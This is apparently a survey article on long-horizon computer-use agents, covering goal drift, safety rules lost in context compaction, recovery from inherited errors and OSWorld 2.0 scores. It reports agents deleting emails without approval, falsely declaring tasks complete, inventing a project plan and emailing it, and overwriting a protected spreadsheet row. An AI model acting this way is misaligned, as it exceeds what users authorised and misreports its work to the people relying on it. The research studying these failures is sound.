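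GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. However, it sometimes failed to sell all its old shares. Across models, failing to sell old shares was a bigger problem than buying the wrong ones.

Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. They infer that models copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, an agent that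 has to treat an invoice differently after archiving 200 newsletters in a row is more likely to drift than one that has first read a document of the same length.

Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under 30 steps of pressure to abandon their goal and found almost no drift. Length mattered more when the models took over a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. With a 16-step history, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps, but with a 32-step history, only GPT-5.1 did.

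In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents broke their instructions more often under pressure, and the number of steps had a less consistent effect. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that the trading simulations apply far more open and persistent pressure than an office agent is likely to meet. The simulations can show how drift arises, but not how often it happens on a desktop.

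### Rules lost in compaction

The largest changes in behaviour appear when the harness compacts the history. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaned up an email inbox under the rule that it must not delete anything without the user's approval. The harness compacted the history once it exceeded 100,000 tokens. None of the 100 sessions contained an unauthorised deletion before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary left out the rule. When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, 13 sessions still contained unauthorised deletions. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five wordings of the user's next message, so they aren't fully independent.

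*Governance Decay* (2026) tested more directly whether the missing rule caused the violations. Models never broke a policy while its full text was in the context, but did so in 30% of runs after one compaction. The model GLM broke the policy in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the policy was put back into the same summary. The uncompressed history in that comparison was only 5,900 tokens long, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether models also follow rules less reliably in a very long history that stays intact. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same contrast in five models, with a violation rate of 0% when the summary kept the rules and 87% when it left them out.

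In these experiments, the harness sets the point at which behaviour changes. An agent that compacts at 100,000 tokens may behave perfectly until then and differently one step later, so a curve fitted to the earlier steps would not predict the change. Each further compaction adds to the risk. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) points out that a compaction method that cannot recognise safety rules shortens them like any other text. If each compaction independently had a 70% chance of keeping a rule, the rule would have a 17% chance of surviving five compactions.

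Some violations come early in a run, and compaction doesn't cause all of the late ones. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) recorded when agents first broke a rule in long coding runs. Of the 11 runs in which GPT-5.4 broke a rule, only 1 had a violation before the first compaction, and none of GPT-5.3-Codex's 10 did. Other models usually broke a rule before the first compaction, so a faulty summary can't explain most of their violations.

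Keeping the whole history may not be enough either. In *AstronOS*, Nie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model plan a software update, either in one session or across three fresh sessions with new test results arriving in between. In a single session, the model passed 14 or 15 of 15 runs with each of five methods of supplying information. Across three sessions, it passed 2 of 15 when it received the full history and none when it received a text summary, a structured record or the original documents. With the company's system, which checks each decision before storing it for the next session, it passed 14. The experiment covers only five multi-session text tasks, and Nie and colleagues were testing their own product. Still, the full history omitted nothing, so the model given that history must have struggled to work out which earlier decisions still applied.

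### Repetition and dependence

A task can be long because it repeats the same job many times or because each step needs the result of the one before. The MD5 experiment is almost entirely of the second kind. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) studies repetition in real computer use, with 100 tasks such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report or marking a class's exam papers. Each receipt or paper takes about as many steps as an entire OSWorld task, and a complete task takes roughly 50 to 200 steps.

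Wu and colleagues divided the tasks into two tiers by how many steps people needed. The best agent, GPT-5.4, scored 68% and 51%, apparently on the shorter and longer tiers respectively. Depending on the field of work, the agent's score was 12 to 22 points lower on the longer tier, while people's scores were 6 to 12 points lower. Lengthening a task by repetition therefore seems to lower the agent's score more than a person's, though the tiers may differ in other ways.

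Wu and colleagues had a coordinating program give each receipt or paper to a separate agent, and the results got worse. Splitting up the work should help if the repeated jobs are independent, but these agents worked in the same document, so an entry in the wrong field could displace the next one, and any wrong amount made the total wrong.

A partial score can distinguish the two kinds of length when binary completion can't. Suppose an agent enters 20 receipts and has a 97% chance of getting each one right. If the entries are independent, it gets all 20 right 54% of the time, and on average 97% of the entries are correct. If the first mistake spoils every later entry, it still gets all 20 right 54% of the time, but on average only 74% of the entries are correct.

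### Why a long run does not mean a long task

Sorting existing runs by how many steps they took can't replace these experiments, because failure can itself make a run longer. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that failed runs on real interface tasks were 2.8 times as long as successful ones for EvoCUA-8B and 2.5 times as long for Qwen3-VL-8B, both small open models. In many of the failed runs, the agent got stuck repeating actions that changed nothing. In others, it opened the wrong page or changed the wrong setting, continued with plausible steps and then declared the task done.

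Some of the failed tasks may have been longer to begin with, but stalls would produce the same pattern even if every task required the same number of steps. Suppose an agent attempts a ten-step task 100 times. It finishes in ten steps in 80 runs, and in the other 20 it clicks a dead button until the test stops it at step 28. The failed runs are all longer than the successful ones, even though the task was the same each time. If the tester raises the limit to 100 steps, the failed runs become ten times as long as the successful ones without any change in the agent.

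Failed runs can also be much shorter than successful ones. Nearly half of the MD5 runs that gave no answer stopped within the first 24 of 196 calls. Because the number of steps in a run depends partly on how the agent fails, a tester measuring the effect of length has to fix the horizon before the run starts. $H^*$ does this, but its value depends on whether the agent is allowed to replace clicks with a script.

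## Experiments that hand an agent its own earlier mistake

A takeover experiment can show whether an agent that failed a long task overlooked its mistake or noticed it and could not repair it, which can't be determined from the final score. The experimenter takes a recorded run that failed, restores both the machine and the agent's history to a point soon after the mistake, and lets an agent continue from there.

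*Recovery-Bench* (Letta, 2025) had models continue from failed terminal runs and found that their results differed markedly from those on fresh tasks. Letta attributed the difficulty to both the damaged environment and the errors left in the history. Menon and colleagues similarly had newer models continue trading simulations in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, brought the takeover experiment to long desktop tasks that span several applications.

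### Chaining tasks so that a mistake can spread

Hu and colleagues started from MyPCBench, a set of 184 tasks on the computer of a fictional office manager who uses 17 web applications. A language model turned each task into a graph whose nodes are operations, such as looking up a record or creating an event, and whose edges carry values from one operation to the next. A program ran each graph on a fresh copy of the machine and recorded every value it produced and every database cell it wrote. This record of correct values is the task's "gold lineage". The graphs for 135 of the 184 tasks passed the checks.

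Two tasks can form a chain if one's output can replace a value stated in the other's instruction. Suppose an agent has to find out when a flight lands in one task and book a restaurant table for 12 June in another. In the chained task, it has to book the table for the day the flight lands, so an agent that looks up the wrong flight also books the wrong day. Chaining tasks this way produced 477 workflows, typically with three source tasks and 22 operations. An efficient agent needs roughly 85 to 150 steps to complete a workflow of that size.

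Many of the original checks only tested whether a run's outputs agreed with each other, so a run with the same wrong date throughout could pass. Hu and colleagues tied the checks to the gold lineage. They then made 17,857 corruptions, each to a single intermediate value, and about two-thirds showed up in a check or in the final result. They kept only workflows in which at least half of the corruptions showed up.

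### From a failed run to a test state

GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K3 and three weaker open models attempted the workflows, and the test set draws on 619 of their failed runs. Hu and colleagues compared each failed run with the gold lineage to find the root cause, and human annotators checked the result. The root cause is the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which it could still have completed the task.

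Planning and perception errors made up 57.3% of the root causes. For example, EvoCUA-32B opened the 2023 tax return although the 2024 one was on the same page. Execution errors, such as a click in the wrong place, made up 19.1%.

To build a test state, experts repair any unrelated mistakes that come before the root cause. The test software restores the original snapshot and replays the repaired steps, the root cause and the next $d$ steps, where $d$ is 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25. It keeps the result only if the machine ends in the same state as in the original run. The agent then receives the instruction and the history, presented as its own, with no warning, and has up to 100 more steps. Its context holds only the 20 most recent screenshots.

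This gives 2,250 test states, from 602 at $d=0$ to 231 at $d=25$. The count falls as $d$ grows because some runs end too soon after the mistake, and because Hu and colleagues never hand over a run after the step where the error becomes visible.

### The Sweetgreen order

In one of the failed runs, the user asks Kimi-K3 for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a salad chain. The agent needs his order history to know what that is, but at step 3 it fails to open it. It carries on regardless, and the error becomes visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reports that it has finished. If $t_r$ is the step of the root cause and $t_e$ the step of the first visible sign, the error delay is

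$$D = t_e - t_r = 43 - 3 = 40$$

If a test had stopped this run at step 20, a script that looks for the completed order would have scored it 0, the same as a careful but slow agent. The record would include the root cause and the 17 steps after it, but not the consequence or any other explicit sign of the mistake, so the error delay would be censored at 17 steps. A tester with the gold lineage, which gives the correct value at every step, could still have found the mistake.

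Delays like this were common. The error became visible before the end of the run in 602 of the 619 failures. The median delay between the root cause and the first visible sign was 17 steps, and 78.1% of errors took three or more steps to surface. In 361 of the 602 runs (60%), the first sign came at the final step.

These figures depend on the length of the runs, because a mistake 10 steps before the end can't have a delay of more than 10. When the first sign is the agent's false report at the end, the delay partly measures how long the agent kept working, and the same mistake might have stayed hidden longer in a longer task. On the other hand, Hu and colleagues chose the workflows partly because a wrong value can travel far in them before another operation exposes it, so the median delay may differ from 17 steps in ordinary desktop work.

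### Noticing an error and repairing it

The table shows how four of the agents did on their own failures. In each cell, the first figure is awareness, the percentage of runs in which the agent recognised a problem in the earlier work. The second is pass@3, the percentage of tasks it completed in at least one of three runs.

| Agent (test states) | $d=0$ | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
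| GPT 5.5 (69) | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (139) | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 (175) | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B (613) | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |

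Awareness never exceeded 44.0%, and pass@3 never exceeded 25.5%. The other two agents completed almost nothing.

Every takeover comes at or before the step where the error becomes visible, and a judge model looks for recognition only in the agent's first three pieces of reasoning. To count as aware, an agent often has to doubt work that still looks fine, so low awareness does not mean that the agents ignored visible errors. The measure is more lenient in another way, since the agent doesn't have to identify the right error.

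Agents passed the workflow's final check only slightly more often when they recognised a problem than when they didn't (15.6% of runs against 12.2%, averaged over the six agents). The difference was in the same direction for every agent, but awareness may not have caused it, because errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to fix.

These percentages don't fit well with the pass@3 figures. One agent passed the final check in more than 31% of its single runs, both aware and unaware, yet no agent reached that level on pass@3, which allows three attempts. The difference in graders could explain the gap, since a program runs the final check, while pass@3 relies on a judge model that erred on the strict side in a comparison with people. Hu and colleagues also describe pass@3 in one place as success in all three runs, which would explain the gap too. The comparison between aware and unaware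 runs uses a single grader, so it doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

Telling agents about the error tests more directly whether awareness helps. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) did this with 12 models that act by calling software functions instead of using a screen. In phone-support and banking tasks, the models corrected the error in 9 of 455 runs without help, in 11 when told that an earlier action was wrong, in 14 when told which one, and in 54 when given a repair plan. Across all the tasks it attempted, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, fully recovered in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a plan.

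Agents also do better when they know what state to restore. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) drove desktop agents off course and measured whether they returned to an earlier state. The agents rarely did so by themselves, but telling them to restore a particular state raised their success rate by an average of about 18 percentage points. Agents therefore have some ability to repair damage but don't use it during ordinary work, and merely telling them that an error occurred is not enough to make them use it.

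Agents may be getting better at noticing their mistakes faster than they are getting better at repairing them. In the phone-support and banking tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. Most of the other models were open models. GPT-6.1-sol is also newer than any agent in CUA-Recovery, so the 44% maximum may already be out of date.

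### When the cause leaves the screenshot history

Between $d=20$ and $d=25$, awareness rose for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 while their pass@3 fell. Hu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the consequences of an error build up as its root cause moves out of view. In the Sweetgreen run, an agent that takes control 25 steps after the mistake starts from step 28 and has screenshots from roughly the last 20 steps. It may notice that the order looks odd, but it can't see the failed attempt at step 3 to open the order history. To repair the order, it has to work out where the information came from and look it up again.

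The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. GPT 5.5 has only 69 test states across all six depths, and Claude's fall from 7.7% to zero could be due to a single task, since one success in 13 is 7.7%. Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B became less aware over the same interval. EvoCUA-32B, which has far more test states, shows a similar divergence earlier. From $d=0$ to $d=15$, its awareness rose from 24.7% to 30.4% while its pass@3 fell from 6.4% to 3.7%. Its history still included the root-cause screenshot at those depths, so losing the screenshot can't be the only reason for the divergence.

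The depths also cover different failures, because a state at $d=25$ exists only if the error stayed hidden for at least 25 steps. The later columns of the table therefore leave out errors that surfaced quickly. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier takeover test on short OSWorld tasks, with takeovers up to five steps after the mistake. All 12 agents did worse at depth 5 than at depth 0, with Qwen3-VL-Plus falling from 55.1% to 33.5%. This is better evidence that delay makes recovery harder, though only over a few steps.

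### How far the results reach

CUA-Recovery uses only failed runs. If an agent clicked the wrong button and corrected itself two steps later, the run might have succeeded and been excluded. The low scores therefore measure recovery from mistakes that had already caused the agent to fail once. Agents probably recover more often from mistakes in general.

This selection also makes agents hard to compare, because each agent took over its own failures and the tasks that defeat a strong agent may contain subtler errors. Kimi-K3 completes 66.9% of MyPCBench tasks from a clean start but was aware of at most 18.5% of its inherited errors, while OpenCUA-72B completes 5.1% and was aware of at most 26.1%. *UndoBench* (2026) avoids this comparison problem by running the same tasks with and without an injected fault. Success fell from 83.54% without the fault to 39.03% with it.

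Some inherited errors may be impossible to fix. In one CUA-Recovery run, GPT 5.5 invented the details of a project plan and emailed them to a colleague for approval, and it could not unsend the message afterwards. Dokme and colleagues checked each of their 129 test states for a possible fix before running any agent. They found one for 57, proved that none existed for 15 and could not determine whether one existed for the rest. With a plan, the best model fully recovered only 54% of the time, even on the telephone, banking and scripted tool-use errors that had a known fix.

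An agent may also fail because the rest of the task is too hard for it. On 18 of their test states, Dokme and colleagues gave models the exact commands that would correct the error. Compared with giving them a repair plan, this raised the rate of correction by 14.4 percentage points but the rate of full recovery by only 3.3 points (the confidence interval includes zero). Pass@3 in CUA-Recovery combines the ability to repair the error with the ability to finish the task.

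The repaired histories make the experiment cleaner than a real session because each test state contains exactly one root cause. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent handles several mistakes at once. Replay also requires a machine that responds identically each time. Hu and colleagues turned off automatic updates and notifications, and Bang and colleagues kept only runs that gave consistent results when replayed. In real use, other people can reveal an error sooner, for instance when a colleague replies that the date in an email is wrong.

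### Similar failures in terminals and code

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs outside graphical interfaces: 1,851 terminal tasks, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, including runs that succeeded. The agent may later correct its first mistake, so that mistake is not necessarily a root cause.

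Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Among failed terminal and software runs, 84.1% ended on a step that looked correct. In some successful runs, agents also did irreparable damage. One ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of an experiment.

Mistakes came in clusters. In terminal work, the next step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. Some of this gap reflects differences between tasks, since a hard task produces many wrong steps.

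The feedback an agent gets seems to matter a lot. Agents repairing software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute this success to failing tests and error messages. Agents in the terminal usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of their tasks. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and Rahman and colleagues call the comparison between fields directional. If they are right about feedback, agents are at a disadvantage in much office work, because an agent can put a meeting on the wrong day in a calendar without getting an error message.

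A single root cause does not explain every failure. In about 43% of failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) tested and rejected the idea that one wrong tool call early on sends a run off course. Successful and failed runs grew steadily further apart from beginning to end. CUA-Recovery discards failed runs whose root cause remains unresolved, so its results may not apply to gradual failures.

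The turning point is hard to find even when there is one. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in failed runs, and the best picked the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. Accepting answers within three steps of the mistake raised the best results to about half. A tester who asks a general-purpose model where a long run went wrong will often get the wrong step.

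### Training on recoveries

Hu and colleagues also used failed runs to train an agent to recover. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, continue from an erroneous state with a hint that identified the step where the mistake was made. If eight attempts failed, they added the observation that contradicted the agent's work, and after eight more failures they named the affected data. If all of these attempts failed, a stronger model got one attempt. They kept the first continuation that passed the final check and removed the hint, so the training example showed an agent finding and repairing the error by itself.

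They trained the same open model on 8,577 such examples. When the model was tested on its own earlier failures, its awareness, averaged over the six depths, rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Its partial score rose from 5.0% to 16.1%, but its pass@3 rose only from 0.2% to 1.9%. A comparison model trained on the same amount of text from successful runs reached 23.6% awareness, so practice on similar tasks accounts for only a small part of the gain.

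The training also helped on tasks without an inherited error. Pass@3 on MyPCBench rose from 9.2% to 24.5%, against 13.8% for the comparison model. MyPCBench favours the trained model because the training workflows came from its tasks, but the score on Odysseys, a set of tasks on live websites, also rose from 24.1% to 34.9%. When the trained model took over Kimi-K3's failed runs right after the mistake that caused them to fail, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, against 11.6% for Kimi-K3. When it took over its own base model's failed runs 20 or 25 steps after the mistake, it still completed none of the tasks.

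## Benchmark results on desktop work that takes an hour or more

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the original OSWorld, built OSWorld 2.0 to measure how often an agent completes long desktop tasks from a clean start. Takeover experiments can't measure this because they start from runs that have already failed. In June 2026, the best agent fully completed about a fifth of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. A newer model has since completed 44%, but scores vary a lot depending on who runs the test and which version they use.

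### 108 tasks on a prepared computer

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the median task in the original OSWorld, and 69.6% of the tasks take more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it made one tool call per step. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, XLANG Lab rejected tasks that were long only because they repeated one job or strung unrelated jobs together. An agent usually needs what it found or produced early in a task to get the later parts right.

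XLANG Lab built 31 websites for the test, including MailHub (an imitation of Gmail), TeamChat (Slack) and VaultBank (online banking). The test software loads each site's data before a run, so the sites don't change between runs the way live websites do, and reads the data afterwards. The invented names keep an agent from going to the real Gmail after it closes a tab.

In each task, the agent works on an invented user's computer. Names, dates, amounts and old messages agree across the user's email, bank account and files, so the agent can use information from one in another. Many of the documents are real or adapted from real ones. The tasks are plausible office work, but they are not a sample of what people ask agents to do. XLANG Lab's own annotators wrote about 90% of them, after learning the software from tutorials and manuals and taking ideas from Reddit and their own jobs.

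In ten tasks, the test software sends new emails or chat messages while the agent works. In six, the agent has to notice that something is missing or wrong and ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from facts the task's designer supplied. In one of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 filled in nine questionnaires for a student visa document, then noticed that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000. It asked for a new certificate before submitting. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway.

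Tasks have an average of 27.25 scored requirements. The partial score is the weighted share of requirements the agent met, and binary completion counts only tasks in which it met all of them. Scripts check most requirements, and a judge model decides 11.53% of the total score. A run can last at most 500 steps.

### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

In the task that *OSWorld 2.0* describes in most detail, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford. They want to claim back the registration fee, flights and hotels. The receipts are in MailHub, the charges are in VaultBank, and a guide to travel claims is open in a word processor. The claim goes into ExpenseFlow, an imitation of Oracle's expense software.

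At step 9 of the recorded run, the agent looks up the account code for each type of expense in the guide. It then works through the emails. One Airbnb receipt lists four nights at $461.50 each, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent has to claim the total of $2,353.99 rather than one of these amounts. At step 139 it opens an old expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which aren't in the instruction or the emails. At step 249 it checks the receipts against two flights and two Airbnb stays in the bank records. It then runs a Python script that pastes screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents. The agent starts filling in the claim at step 290 and submits it at step 492.

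The agent scored 0.76. It got a detail of the daily allowance wrong and left some images out of the attachments, so the task doesn't count as completed.

The agent read the account codes about 280 steps before it needed them. A thirty-step run, typical for the original OSWorld, would have ended while the agent was still collecting receipts. The task can also change during the run if a new email affects the claim. The evidence contains an inconsistency that the agent should raise with the user.

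### Scores since June 2026

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in XLANG Lab's June experiments, using its highest reasoning effort and several tool calls per step. It completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model passes 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified.

Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project, hosts a leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*. In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 was still first, with 44.3% binary completion and a 77.7% partial score. The table compares this result with other published runs. Anthropic's figures come from Vellum, a software company that reprinted them, and Meta's come from Steel.dev.

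| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Leaderboard |

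Claude Opus 5 appears three times, with completion rates 13 points apart. Chance may explain part of the gap, since one run through 108 tasks has a standard error of nearly five points at this level. The benchmark versions also differ. Steel.dev warns that XLANG Lab changed tasks and grading between its June and August releases, and that Anthropic made further changes for the Fable 5.1 run. OpenAI and Google used only an offline subset of the August tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 72.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 69.2%. The 44.33% on the leaderboard can't come from one run through all 108 tasks, because 47 completed tasks would give 43.52% and 48 would give 44.44%, so that run probably left some tasks out.

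Agents have clearly improved since June. Even the lowest of the three completion rates for Claude Opus 5 in the table is more than ten points above the best June result. Reasoning effort also affects the results, and at low effort the same model scored only 18.8% in one leaderboard run and 22.3% in another. The ranking of the newest models is much less certain than the improvement since June.

Raising the step limit improves some agents' scores much more than others'. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's partial score rises from 20.3% with 150 steps to 39.8% with 300 and 49.1% with 500. GPT-5.5, which makes several tool calls per step, already scores 46.7% with 150 steps and gains nothing between 300 and 500.

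### Why partial scores are so much higher

Claude Opus 4.8 had a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%, so it met about 43% of the requirements, by weight, on the tasks it did not complete. The figure for Claude Opus 5's leaderboard run is about 60%. Much of the gap between the two measures therefore comes from half-finished or badly flawed work, and only some from near misses like the reimbursement claim.

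The failures also cluster in certain tasks. If the agent had the same independent 54.8% chance of meeting each of 27 requirements, it would complete about one task in 11 million. It actually completes a fifth of them, so it must meet every requirement on some tasks and miss many on others.

More computation raised agents' completion rates more than their partial scores. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5 and cost about $72 per task, compared with $25 for GPT-5.5. It completed 20.6% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but its partial score was only 5 points higher.

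GPT-5.5 rarely failed because it ran out of time. XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in the June runs from summaries and scoring records, and people then checked the labels. Running out of steps or time was a substantial problem in only 1 of GPT-5.5's own 108 runs. In 90 of them, it stopped too early or declared the task done when it wasn't. For Claude Opus 4.7, the corresponding numbers were 26 and 86.

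The test itself may cause some of the lost points. About 40% of both models' runs are labeled as having a plausible mismatch between what the agent achieved and what the environment or the grader registered. In the visa application, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 handled the faulty certificate correctly, and the points it still lost were due to a problem in the grader.

### Completion by task length

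Two annotators gave a time range for each task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and XLANG Lab combined the midpoints into one estimate. It then sorted the tasks into five groups and reported how often four of the June models completed them.

| Time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
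| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No model completed any of the 17 longest tasks. With so few tasks, this doesn't rule out a modest success rate, since a model with a 16% chance of completing each one would still fail all 17 about one time in twenty. There is stronger evidence that completion rates fall as tasks get longer. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes and 1 of the 38 longer ones. If length made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

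Longer tasks may also have more requirements, which would lower the binary completion rate even if the agent worked just as carefully throughout. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each requirement would complete 36% of tasks with 20 requirements and 13% of tasks with 40. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that partial scores stay high on the longest tasks, which fits this explanation better than a general collapse in performance late in the run.

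The newer scores don't show whether the completion rate on the 38 longest tasks is still zero. The 70 shorter tasks make up 65% of the test, so Claude Opus 5 could reach 44% without completing any of the longest ones.

### A purchase order whose rules change

In another task, an accountant asks the agent to review purchase requests and fill in an order form. The manager has posted the rules, including spending limits and approved vendors, in a TeamChat channel. While the agent reads the requests, a new message arrives with an exception for a camera that the rules had excluded. Later the manager corrects the rules, raising the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and naming a different hardware vendor.

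The agent has to notice each message, work out which earlier decisions it affects and change those entries. After the correction, a $1,500 laptop that the agent rightly rejected may be allowed, while a $600 monitor that it rightly approved may now come from the wrong vendor. An agent that read the channel only once, at the start, would follow the old rules and fill in the form incorrectly.

The June models failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed the late approval of a colleague's Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval and also changed the protected row.

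XLANG Lab labelled whether each run reached a given difficulty and failed because of it. From these labels, it concludes that agents are weakest when they must recover unstated information, track many items, resolve conflicting sources or keep up with changes. The scores for the two strongest models in this analysis don't show the same pattern. On the ten tasks with new messages, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed 30%, about twice their rate on the whole test, and their partial scores were only three or four points below their averages. GPT-5.5's lowest partial score was on tasks that involve following a tutorial, and Claude Opus 4.7's was on tasks where the screen keeps moving. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did struggle on the tasks with new messages, where its partial score was 22.0%, compared with 41.5% overall.

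These scores are an imperfect measure of any one difficulty, because most tasks combine several and an agent can earn points without facing the intended one. For example, GPT-5.5 passed a browser game by inserting a script that read the screen and pressed the keys. Only ten tasks change during the run, so neither the labels nor the scores can establish that the best agents are especially weak at handling changing information. The purchase-order runs do show that changing information can make them fail.

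### Little effort goes into repair

XLANG Lab also divided the June runs into five-step segments and classified what the agent was doing in each. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of every model's activity. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and roughly 3% on repair, and GPT-5.5 spent close to 3% on each. Checking results took 9.8% on average, while locating things on the screen took 15.5%.

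About 85% of the runs by these two models ended in a result that looked plausible but had wrong values, formatting or other details, so the low figure is unlikely to mean that the agents made few mistakes or fixed them quickly. In some runs the agent noticed a problem but carried on with its plan. The low awareness that Hu and colleagues found in their takeover experiments is consistent with this.

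### Tasks that are short for people and hard for agents

Agents often do poorly even on the shortest tasks, which suggests that length is not the main source of difficulty. XLANG Lab called a task easy for people if it takes less than 30 minutes, and easy for agents if five of the June models had an average partial score above 70%. Only 11.1% of the tasks that were easy for people were also easy for agents, and 44.4% were hard for agents, with an average score below 30%.

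The published percentages imply that only nine tasks take less than 30 minutes, so the 11.1% is a single task. To count as "easy", a task also needed an average of 70% across the five models, which few tasks of any length could reach because two of the models averaged about 22% on the whole test. The share of tasks that were hard for agents still rose with length, to 57.4% for tasks of 30 minutes to two hours and 76.3% for longer ones.

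Some short tasks are hard because of timing. In one, the agent must select a hotel room in Paris while an advertisement moves around the page. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the close button and clicks, but by then the advertisement has moved. *OSWorld 2.0* calls some tasks of this kind structurally impossible for agents that work from separate screenshots. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 got past the advertisement, and GPT-5.5 reached the checkout page by calling the website's hidden functions.

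This fits poorly with METR's finding that human time largely predicts success on software tasks. METR's most cautious estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours. Given the typical slope of METR's curve, the model should succeed on about 84% of tasks that take a person 1.6 hours, but it completed only 27.3% of OSWorld 2.0. The strict scoring probably accounts for some of the difference.

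### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests a broader range of professional work, with more than a thousand tasks from experts in 55 fields. It targets general agents such as Claude Code and Codex that combine screen use with code. Agents work with real software on Windows and Linux, and graders compare the agents' output files with hidden reference files, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks, so a high score is weaker evidence that an agent can handle a desktop than a high score on OSWorld 2.0.

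Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* also shows a gap between finished and partial work. On its archived leaderboard, which covers 147 public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 has a pass rate of 38.2% and an average score of 63.2%. The current version has 122 tasks, according to Snorkel AI. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it with 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. The difference between first and third place is about one task.

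### Length, applications and the reset

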